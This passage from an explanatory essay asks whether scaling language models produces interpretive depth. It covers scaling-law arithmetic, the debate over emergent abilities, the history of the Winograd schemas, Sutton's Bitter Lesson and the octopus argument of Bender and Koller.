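# Whether scale alone will give language models interpretive depth

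## What interpretive depth is and what counts as scale

Interpretive depth, in a language model, is the ability to work out meaning from context, to keep several readings open when more than one is plausible, and to give reasons for a reading when no single one is correct. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that have had further training. Language models have improved mostly because developers have given them more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computing power. Some researchers expect this growth to improve interpretation along with everything else. Others, including those in the humanities-led programme that made the phrase "interpretive depth" current in 2025, think interpretation needs research of its own.

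The dispute is hard to settle as people usually state it, because "interpretation" covers skills that a model can have separately, and "scale alone" can mean several claims, each of which would take different evidence to refute.

### Three abilities and one sentence

Take the request "Leave the door open for him."

Suppose it comes from a housemate, right after the words "The plumber is coming at three and I'll be at work." The door is the front door, and "open" almost certainly means unlocked, since nobody wants the door standing ajar all afternoon. Taking the sentence to be about the plumber's future opportunities would be a mistake. Choosing the one reading that the context settles is called disambiguation. It is the easiest of the abilities to test because there is a correct answer.

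Now a manager sends the same words to her assistant about a candidate who turned down a job last week and is coming by at noon to return his visitor's badge. She may mean the office door, or she may mean that the assistant should be friendly because the firm might make another offer. The sentence has two distinct readings, which linguists call ambiguity, and this time the context doesn't rule out either. A good assistant notices this, estimates the odds (say two to one for the job offer), and then asks which she meant or does both, since either takes little effort. There is still a right answer, because the manager knows what she meant. An examiner could test the skill by showing the message to a hundred people and comparing how they split with the probabilities that a model gives. A model that always took the most likely reading and never registered the other would fail this test, even though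 it would get full marks on the plumber example.

Finally, the sentence could end a short story in which a fisherman has been missing for eleven years and his wife says it to their daughter every night before going up to bed. She may be expressing hope, speaking only from habit by now, or reproaching the daughter, who wants to sell the house. A critic can defend any of these readings from the text, and defending one doesn't make the others errors. This is plurality, the coexistence of several defensible interpretations. It doesn't make every reading a good one. Nothing in the story supports taking the line as advice about ventilation, for example. But there is no answer key, so an examiner can only grade the reasons given for a reading, and examiners will disagree about those too.

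Three related terms come up often. Pragmatics is the study of how context and a speaker's aims shape what an utterance conveys. An implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The housemate who reports back "I left some of the doors open" implies that others are shut. Underspecification is missing information. The plumber message is underspecified but not ambiguous. It leaves out whether to unlock the back door as well, and for how long, so someone who wants to carry it out properly may have to ask.

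*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. This is different from interpretive depth, because the researcher does the interpreting and the model is the object under study. A model could read short stories superbly even if nobody knew how it did so.

### Where the computing power goes

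Developers build a model in stages, and each stage gives them a place to spend more.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model works through an enormous body of text, with no separate explanation of what any sentence means. The text is split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often billions of them) to make the actual next token more probable.

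Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how the model answers. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order. Supervised fine-tuning first trains the model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference optimisation then trains it towards answers that people prefer, using either a separate model that scores answers or, in the simpler direct preference optimisation, pairs of better and worse answers directly.

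Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, usually to write a long chain of reasoning before the final reply. An early form was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps. Wei, Tay and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that this beat ordinary prompting only once models had been trained with about 10^23 operations, which at the time meant roughly 100 billion parameters. So in 2022, longer reasoning did not make up for a model's small size.

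### Three things "scale alone is enough" can mean

The boldest version, the pretraining claim, is that a large enough pretraining run will produce interpretive depth. A more modest version, the tuning claim, adds the general-purpose post-training that any commercial chatbot gets. The any-compute claim allows more computing power wherever it helps, including when the model is answering.

An experiment can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. If larger pretrained models did no better with the manager's message, but ordinary instruction training fixed the problem, that would refute the pretraining claim but not the tuning claim. If models identified both readings only after a long chain of reasoning, that would refute every claim except the any-compute claim. Results can also be mixed. Yu and colleagues found that pretrained models already had some grasp of what speakers imply,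 that this grasp improved with model size and data, and that post-training improved it further.

The any-compute claim is the hardest to refute, and its boundary is vague. Suppose a team collects ten thousand ambiguous requests, pays people to write down the possible readings, and trains a model on the result. The training uses compute, but somebody also had to decide that ambiguity mattered and work out what a good response to it looks like, which is the work that sceptics of scale are asking for. The word "ordinary" makes the tuning claim vague in the same way. A sensible rule is that an improvement no longer counts as coming from scale alone if somebody designed data or rewards for the sake of interpretation.

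### What scale buys, in numbers

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known formula for the return on pretraining. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted one equation to how well each predicted text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. It is the average, over every token in the text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token before seeing it. The loss is 0 if the model always gives the right token a probability of 1, and about 2.3 if that probability is always 1 in 10. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

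E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, which no predictor can remove because writers have choices. After "Leave the door open for", for example, the next word might be "him", "her" or "negotiations". The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, where A sets its size and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. B and β do the same for the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

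With a billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the parameter term is 406.4/1,148, or 0.35. With ten billion, it is 406.4/2,512, or 0.16. Every tenfold increase multiplies the term by about 0.46. The first tenfold step lowers the loss by 0.19, the next by 0.09, and the one after that by 0.04. More parameters always lower the loss, but each step adds ten times as many parameters as the one before and lowers the loss by less than half as much.

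The formula also shows why parameter count is a poor measure of scale. Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing parameters and text together, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter.

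In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the constants by recovering 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitting the equation. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original optimiser had stopped too early, and rounding had made the printed numbers worse. The correction matters mainly for the data term. The old fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, and the new one brings the figure back to around 20. The parameter term hardly changes, with values of 0.36 and 0.16 instead of 0.35 and 0.16. A later check, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), attributes the near-constant ratio of tokens to parameters to α and β being about equal.

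Developers no longer keep to the ratio of 20, which gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many small models are now trained on far more text than this ratio recommends, because small models are cheap to run. A recent model with 8 billion parameters may have been trained on more text than an old one with 175 billion, so comparing models from different generations by parameter count alone can be very misleading.

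### Why a lower average says little about rare readings

The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens have nothing to do with unusual readings. Suppose that in one token out of 10,000 the right prediction depends on catching such a reading, and that a better model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 50%. This large improvement in interpretation lowers the loss on that token by about 3.9, but it lowers the average by only 0.0004. Going from one to ten billion parameters lowered the average by 0.19, nearly 500 times as much. The average can therefore fall as predicted whether or not the model learns the unusual reading, and it could keep falling even if the model got slightly worse at it.

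In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that followed a million tokens of unseen text through five pretraining runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and ended up predicting them better. The survey also presents a hypothesis consistent with this result, that models learn skills in separate units, each possibly quite suddenly. Under this hypothesis, the total loss still looks smooth because some units are useful much more often than others in the training data.

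Rare readings may still improve with scale. Once a model has learned the common patterns, most of the remaining gains are in the rare ones. The token experiment is consistent with this, since the model learned short, common phrases early and slowly refined the unlikely cases later. Someone who believes in scale can fairly say that bigger models are only now starting to learn the patterns that matter for interpretation. But the evidence for that has to come from tests of the readings themselves, not from the loss curve.

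### Sudden gains and strict marking

For several years the debate about scale was about a different question, whether large models acquire abilities all at once. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. One of their examples is Word in Context, a test that shows a model two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same sense in both. "Door", for instance, has different senses in "lock the door" and "the door to a settlement". Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected the Word in Context result was due to the model's design, which reads text in only one direction, and suggested a two-directional one. Google's PaLM later scored above chance by scaling the one-directional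 design to 540 billion parameters, without the change they had suggested.

Was the jump real, though? In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most such jumps come from the marking scheme. Say an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. Now let p rise in even steps with size, from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9. The score on whole answers goes from 0.2% to 8% to 59%. On a chart this looks like nothing, then almost nothing, then a breakthrough, though the model improved by the same amount each time. (The independence assumption is false, as the paper admits in a footnote, but the curves come out the right shape.)

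They checked this on arithmetic with four GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved steadily instead of jumping, and a larger set of test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which both mark an answer as either right or wrong.

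Wei and colleagues had already warned in their paper that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer. The multiple-choice half of the 2023 argument addresses those tasks. If a model's probability for the correct sense of "door" rises from 40% to 49%, its score on that item stays at zero, but at 51% the item is marked correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth, the jumps on those tasks disappeared.

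*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a good reply to this. People often care about the strict measure, and researchers may find a smooth substitute only after the jump has happened. For example, a model that gets 49% of the way to unlocking the door for the plumber still hasn't let him in.

The strict measure is useless for the manager's message for a different reason. Marking a single chosen reading right or wrong gives no credit for noticing the other one, so the scores don't measure that ability, whether they rise smoothly or suddenly.

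### What later work found

The two papers and the models they tested are now old, and later work does not fully support either side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous metrics such as the Brier score to score models on two large multiple-choice exams, one in English and one in Chinese. Performance still jumped once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Barez and colleagues conclude from this and newer studies that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also appear in the loss on single examples and inside the models. They say it is still unclear which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in the mechanism.

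To forecast interpretation, it is more useful to ask whether accuracy on a given task follows from scale at all. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason that accuracy is so hard to predict. They tested five families of open models, none above 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice tests and measured how closely results on each item tracked training compute. On a set of science questions, the raw log-probability of the right answer tracked compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of items. The share dropped to 40% when they measured that probability relative to the other options, and it was lower still for plain accuracy. Scaling raises the probability of the right answer, but it also changes the probabilities of the particular wrong answers, and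 accuracy depends on which answer is most probable. Choosing between readings has the same structure. A bigger model may assign a higher probability to both "unlock the front door" and "stay on good terms", and the formula for average loss doesn't predict which gains more.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale in 18 of them, or 39%. Results on the other 28 were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, improved suddenly, or got worse as models got larger (inverse scaling). Scores on one test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. This is one reason for caution about the 39% figure, since some of the irregularity may come from how researchers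 run the experiments.

More careful methods do find some regularity. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces simple formulas with a small network trained to extend the curves, using the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Its predictions of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for the standard curve. Both results concern tasks with an answer key. Forecasting how models will handle the fisherman's wife would first require a way to score their answers.

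## 1960 to 2022: sentences said to need understanding, and the models that solved them

Long before anyone studied scaling laws, researchers collected short sentences that any child can read and predicted that computers would misread them. They argued that finding the one right reading of each sentence takes knowledge of the world that the sentence doesn't supply.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), a logician who had worked on machine translation at MIT, made the best-known prediction of this kind in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In his example, a child called Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The example assumes that "pen" has only two senses, something to write with and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader takes it to be the playpen without noticing that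 there was a choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer reach the same reading.

His reason was that understanding the sentence requires knowing that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens and smaller than playpens, a fact found in neither the sentence nor a dictionary. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". The encyclopedia would have to be infinite, because someone who knows that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People work these things out when they need them. He wrote in 1960 that nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the same inferences in the same circumstances.

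Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the surrounding words, but fails for a machine that has only the words. A modern language model uses the surrounding words, as Weaver suggested, but unlike the machine Bar-Hillel described, it has also learned from billions of other sentences, written by people who knew facts such as the size of a toy box.

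Bar-Hillel limited his 1960 claim to the "foreseeable future" and admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences turn up. He concluded that as long as they turned up at all, a human editor would have to correct the machine's output. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and thought it "quite certain" that autonomous machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts. Oettinger (1963) agreed with the main outlines of the critique and called it too well known to repeat.

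The argument could fail in two ways. A machine might pick up the knowledge without anyone writing it in, or it might choose the right sense without having the knowledge at all. When machines began to get such sentences right, researchers disagreed about which had happened.

### Councilmen, demonstrators and the trouble with rules

The later tests take their name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) quotes it at the start of its history of the subject: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, though the grammar is the same. Readers can tell because they know that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, and that a council is more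 likely to refuse people who advocate violence than to advocate it. Translators face the same problem. German, for instance, has one word for "it" when referring to a shovel and another for a rake, so a translator must first decide which tool the pronoun means.

In the same year, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a reason in *What Computers Can't Do* to expect trouble even if somebody did write the encyclopedia. A fact helps only if the machine can tell that it is relevant, and relevance depends on the situation. A programmer can add a rule for recognising situations, but which features of a situation matter depends on a wider situation, which requires another rule. For example, "officials dislike disorder" helps a reader interpret Winograd's sentence in an ordinary town, but misleads if the councilmen are hoping to provoke a riot. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could write context down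 as a set of rules. His argument is strongest against programs that work by explicit rules, as most AI programs did in 1972, and its implications for a network that learns from examples are much less clear.

### A test in which one word flips the answer

In 2010 Hector Levesque, of the University of Toronto, proposed turning sentences like Winograd's into an exam. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern published a fuller design in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* in 2012. They wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They objected that the test requires deception, since a machine has to invent a height and parents for itself, and that two judges may read the same transcript differently.

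Their exam consists of short questions. In one of them, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to say which of the two is too big. The answer is the trophy. Replacing "big", which they call the special word, with its alternate, "small", changes the answer to the suitcase. Each such pair of sentences is a Winograd schema, and an exam contains one sentence from each pair, picked at random.

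Swapping the special word defeats any rule of thumb that ignores it. For example, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "suitcase" to both versions and be right about one of them. Its expected score on a random selection of questions is therefore 50%, the same as from tossing a coin.

Tricks that use the special word are harder to rule out. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it was going so fast", a program can get the answer from knowing that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Levesque and colleagues recommended replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also excluded sentences in which only one noun could fit, such as one about women who stop taking pills because they are pregnant, or because they are carcinogenic. They called the remaining schemas "Google-proof", meaning that a large collection of text would probably not help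 much, provided nobody had posted the answers online. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the two words could flip the answer in the example of the councillors and demonstrators. In their view, the only explanation of how people find the answer is that they use what they know.

Writing schemas was slow. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and researchers usually report results on the first 273. In one of the studies that Kocijan and colleagues list, people scored about 92% on a large part of that set. In most of the studies of similar collections, they scored between 90% and 96%.

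The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted the exam from the start. In February 2011 he wrote to Davis that it would attract clever brute-force techniques for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Two years later Charles Ortiz and others suggested that a system should also have to explain its choice. The organisers decided against this because they saw no clear way to mark explanations.

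### From coin-tossing to 90%

The only contest took place in 2016. Because schemas were scarce, the organisers opened with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems that came from published texts and had no flipped twin. Six systems entered, and the best got 58%. New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the contest's official page, records that nobody won a prize and there was no second round. Most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge that the published examples required, and these programs did no better than chance on new examples. Bar-Hillel had described this failure in 1960, when he wrote of ad hoc procedures "whose futility would show itself in the next example".

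Language models offered another way to resolve the pronoun. Researchers replace it with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and see which version of the sentence the model gives the higher probability. They don't have to supply any facts about luggage. The scores below come from the survey by Kocijan and colleagues. The third column shows whether the developers also fine-tuned the model on similar pronoun problems.

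| Year | System | Fine-tuned on similar problems | 273 schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with a search for relevant knowledge | no | 57.1% | |
| 2018 | Small purpose-built language models | no | 63.7% | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% | |
| 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% | |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | T5 | yes | | 91.3% |

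Two models scored near 90% on the schemas, but only GPT-3's score counts as evidence about scale alone. RoBERTa reached 90.1% after training on thousands of pronoun problems that people had written for the purpose, and under the rule used here, an improvement stops counting as scale alone once somebody designs data for interpretation. GPT-3 scored 88.3% without such training, up from 70.7% for GPT-2, an earlier and far smaller model in the same series that also had none. This is good evidence for the pretraining claim as far as these sentences go. But RoBERTa has about 355 million parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, so purpose-made data gave a model roughly 500 times smaller a similar score, which matters to anyone deciding where to spend money.

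WinoGrande, the source of that data, was an attempt to rebuild the Winograd Schema Challenge after models had begun to do well on it. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 problems. The researchers then trained many simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representations of the sentences and removed the problems that more than three quarters of the classifiers could solve, on the theory that problems this easy must contain a giveaway. About 12,000 problems remained.

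Kocijan and colleagues criticized the WinoGrande problems. The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, so by their count 56% of the surviving problems have no twin, and therefore no guarantee against being solved by tricks. Some problems contain their own answer, such as one that mentions "square tablecloths" and then asks whether the tables or the tablecloths were square. Others can be solved by word association. A reader who knows only that "anxiety" goes with "nerves" can tell which of two patients had terrible nerves. The fine-tuned T5 reached 91.3% within about two years of the set's release, compared with 94% for people. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023, with five worked examples in the prompt.

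### Right answers and doubtful reasons

Surface cues may explain some of the models' success. In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that a program could solve 37 of the 273 schemas (13.6%) from simple associations. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program could choose the roof because people repair roofs far more often than trees.

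A program that got all 37 of these right and guessed at random on the other 236 would score about 57%, which is what the rule-based system of 2018 scored. The cues could therefore account for all of that early success, but not for RoBERTa's 90.1%. Even if RoBERTa got all 37 from associations, it must have answered about 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%.

Elazar and colleagues made a broader objection in 2021. They attributed the apparent progress to lax marking, subtler artefacts that had survived the filters, and leakage of knowledge and reasoning from large training sets. Existing models scored significantly lower when the team corrected the task, training and marking for these problems. Marking matters because a program that always answers "trophy" earns half marks for that schema under the ordinary rule, but nothing if credit requires getting both twin sentences right. Kocijan and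 colleagues note, however, that Elazar's team studied fine-tuned systems, so the result doesn't directly apply to GPT-3. Leakage is still a worry for GPT-3, since the schemas had been on the web for years when its developers collected their text. But it scored 77.7% on the newer WinoGrande sentences, which suggests that memory of the old ones isn't the main explanation.

In the most telling test, researchers wrote correct and incorrect explanations for each of the 273 schemas and asked models that had chosen the right referent to pick the right explanation too. At the time of the survey, the models often could not. Translation systems from about the same time also handled such pronouns badly. If a model had learned that small things fit into large ones, one would expect it to use this knowledge in more than one kind of task.

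Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern from the original team, had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve these pronouns because people use it to do so. They now called this a mistake. In terms of the playpen, they think that machines found a way to choose the right reading without having the knowledge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) similarly concludes that the test had weaknesses a system could exploit without human-level intelligence. Kocijan and colleagues' wider complaint, that language models lack reliable common sense, rests on GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and much stronger models have appeared since, but their conclusion about the test doesn't depend on which model is tested.

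### The bitter lesson

Eight months before RoBERTa's result, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made a general argument that predicts this kind of episode. Rich Sutton is a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. His short essay doesn't mention language models. It draws on 70 years of AI research, in which he thinks the same pattern kept recurring. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing power keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a general method that can use much more of it wins.

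Sutton's cases are well chosen. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn replaced methods designed by hand around edges and cylinders. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He also says the contents of minds are too complex to build in, so researchers should build in only methods that can find those contents.

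This is almost a reply to Bar-Hillel. Both think nobody can write the encyclopedia, but Sutton doesn't infer that machines must do without it. The schemas also fit Sutton's pattern. One logic-based program described by Kocijan and colleagues solved 84.2% of the 285 sentences when people prepared the input and supplied the background knowledge by hand. With an automatic parser preparing the input, it solved fewer than half. The reasoning worked, but getting sentences and facts into the program was hard, and language models learned that part from text.

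RoBERTa doesn't fit neatly into either side's argument. Nobody built rules about suitcases into it, so a follower of Sutton can claim it as a win for learning. But someone decided that pronouns mattered and paid for the examples. Sutton objects to building in answers, but his essay doesn't say whether choosing what a system should learn is the same mistake.

A more serious limit is that all of his cases can be scored. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong. Search and learning need such a signal to improve, and pronoun questions provide one because they have correct answers. The history of chess gives little guidance about tasks where competent judges disagree on what a good answer is. Anyone who wants to extend the lesson to literary interpretation first has to explain where the signal would come from.

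### An octopus on the telegraph line

A year after Sutton's essay, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that one kind of scaling cannot produce understanding. "NLU" stands for natural language understanding. In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see the islands, but he is very good at statistics, and in time he can predict how B will answer A. Then he cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

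The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, he successfully replies "Cool idea, great job!", a phrase that B often used. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say, because he has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything.

The argument behind the story starts from a definition of meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. Bender and Koller write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, the purpose a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding is recovering i from e. By this definition, an assistant who works out what her manager wants done about a door has understood the message.

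They add that a language model is trained only to predict strings of text, so its training data contains only the expressions. Their argument depends on the claim that expressions alone don't contain enough information to recover the pairs. To support it, they imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but given no examples of what any program does when it runs. Asking it to run a program seems unfair, they think, because the code never contained the information needed to do so. A model trained on vast amounts of English and, separately, on vast numbers of photographs, with nothing to link the two, is in the same position if someone asks it how many dogs in a picture are jumping.

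It follows that a system trained on form alone cannot learn meaning, however much form it is given. If this is right, the pretraining claim is false for models of every size. Bender and Koller also predict that a system without meaning will sooner or later respond wrongly, because people keep having new things to say about a changing world and the system would have to memorise endlessly many responses. When they typed the bear emergency into GPT-2, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

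They limit the argument in ways that popular retellings tend to omit. It doesn't apply to models that learn from text paired with images or with records of successful communication, or even from reading tests that label how one sentence relates to another. Post-training on human judgements is arguably exempt too, in which case the argument doesn't refute the tuning claim. They also consider machine translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages. They say that if these became as accurate as systems trained on translated pairs, it would show, surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Bar-Hillel had assumed that it does.

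### Where the replies hit

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute the definition. They read the octopus story as assuming that words get their meaning from the objects they refer to, and they give examples where that seems wrong. "Justice" has no object to point at. A "perpetual motion machine" can't exist, yet people understand the phrase. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a barcode, or in a country of intelligent ants a smell, and nobody who knows the word has thought of all these cases in advance. They argue that the concept depends on its relations to other concepts, since you pay for a stamp and put it on a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, which philosophers call the conceptual role theory of meaning, a model that has learned how "stamp", "letter" and "payment" relate to one another has learned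 part of what they mean.

These examples don't fully answer Bender and Koller, who define meaning through communicative intents and say explicitly that intents can concern bank accounts or purely hypothetical worlds. A person who talks about a perpetual motion machine intends something by it even though the machine can't exist. The reply therefore has to address intentions too, and Piantadosi and Hill are more tentative about those. They "consider it probable" that large models do some implicit planning when they produce a sentence, less explicit and less sophisticated than a person's. They also say these models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words. That is a large concession about interpretation, since working out what someone is hinting at depends on guessing what they want.

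Piantadosi and Hill's better argument is against the claim that text contains too little information. People's concepts produced the text, so it carries traces of how those concepts relate, much as the moon's movements carry traces of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill borrow a result about dynamical systems, that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a many-dimensional process from a single series of measurements. They also cite experiments in which a model trained only on text recovered key parts of the geometry of colours, such as which colours are close to each other, and language models given a few real examples could line up their own structure with the real one. These results make it risky to declare, without testing, what a learner can't extract from text, though they don't show that text contains everything.

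They also cite as evidence that language models solve Winograd schemas, which they take to require sensitivity to conceptual roles. In the same year, Kocijan and colleagues used the same scores to show that a system can solve the schemas without common sense. They can't both be right about what the scores mean, and to find out who is, one has to look inside the model or test the same knowledge in a different task. The linguist Chris Potts discussed research that looks inside models in a talk that *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) summarises. Another researcher had tested whether the causal relations between a network's internal activations mirrored those in the material it was processing, and in several important cases, including BERT models, they did. Potts's own similar research suggests that large language models represent which concepts entail which others, which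 also counts against the claim that form carries too little information. Potts also discussed models that learn from sequences of images and events as well as words, so the claim that training contains only text is no longer true of them.

One can also accept the whole argument about meaning and reject only the prediction that the gap will show. The bear scene is persuasive largely because the octopus has so little to go on. He has overheard two people's small talk, while a large model has been trained on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, and it could pass on good advice about sticks even if it had never connected the word to a stick. Bender and Koller allow that pattern matching may score well where nobody expects perfection. If interpretive depth is something a model does, and not an inner state, their argument matters only insofar as the missing meaning leads to mistakes,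 and with pronouns it led to fewer than they or Bar-Hillel would have guessed.

### What the schemas left out

Researchers identified disambiguation as a barrier and explained why text statistics would not overcome it, but larger models that learned from text overcame it within about two years of the first better-than-chance result. Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program will read "pen" as "playpen" no longer holds, though he could still point out that a system with 90% accuracy needs an editor. Readers will probably weigh this history against any new claim that some reading task is permanently out of reach.

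The same scores are weak evidence that a model can keep two readings open, because the exam's designers removed every sentence that would have tested this. Levesque and colleagues give an example of a sentence they rejected: "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition." Frank may be pleased for himself or for his friend. They judged the sentence too ambiguous to be useful and rewrote it, making Bill a longtime rival and Frank either "vindicated" or "crushed". This was right for their purpose, but it means a model could score 100% without ever registering that a sentence has a second reading, since right-or-wrong marking gives no credit for that. The scores are still relevant, because a model has to assign some probability to both candidates to choose between them. But nobody needed to check whether those probabilities match the way human readers would divide.

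The evidence is weaker still for texts with several defensible readings. The exam never asked for reasons, and the models did poorly when researchers asked them to choose reasons. Its answers also depend on a shared background. In one schema, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to decide which of them is "hurt" and which is "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues remark that this might not work as well in a culture where college is nearly free. Bar-Hillel (1954), in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?*, had already treated literature as a separate case. He wrote that a good translator of a novel needs imagination, some creative ability, and knowledge of the author's life and cultural background and the society in which the story takes place, none of which is needed to work out whether the trophy is too big.

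## 2022 to 2025: whether implied meaning is learned from size or from tuning

A Winograd schema puts both candidate answers in the sentence, and the reader only has to pick one. An implicature is harder in one respect, because the reader has to infer a meaning that the sentence doesn't state. For example, someone who answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves" plainly means no, but doesn't say so.

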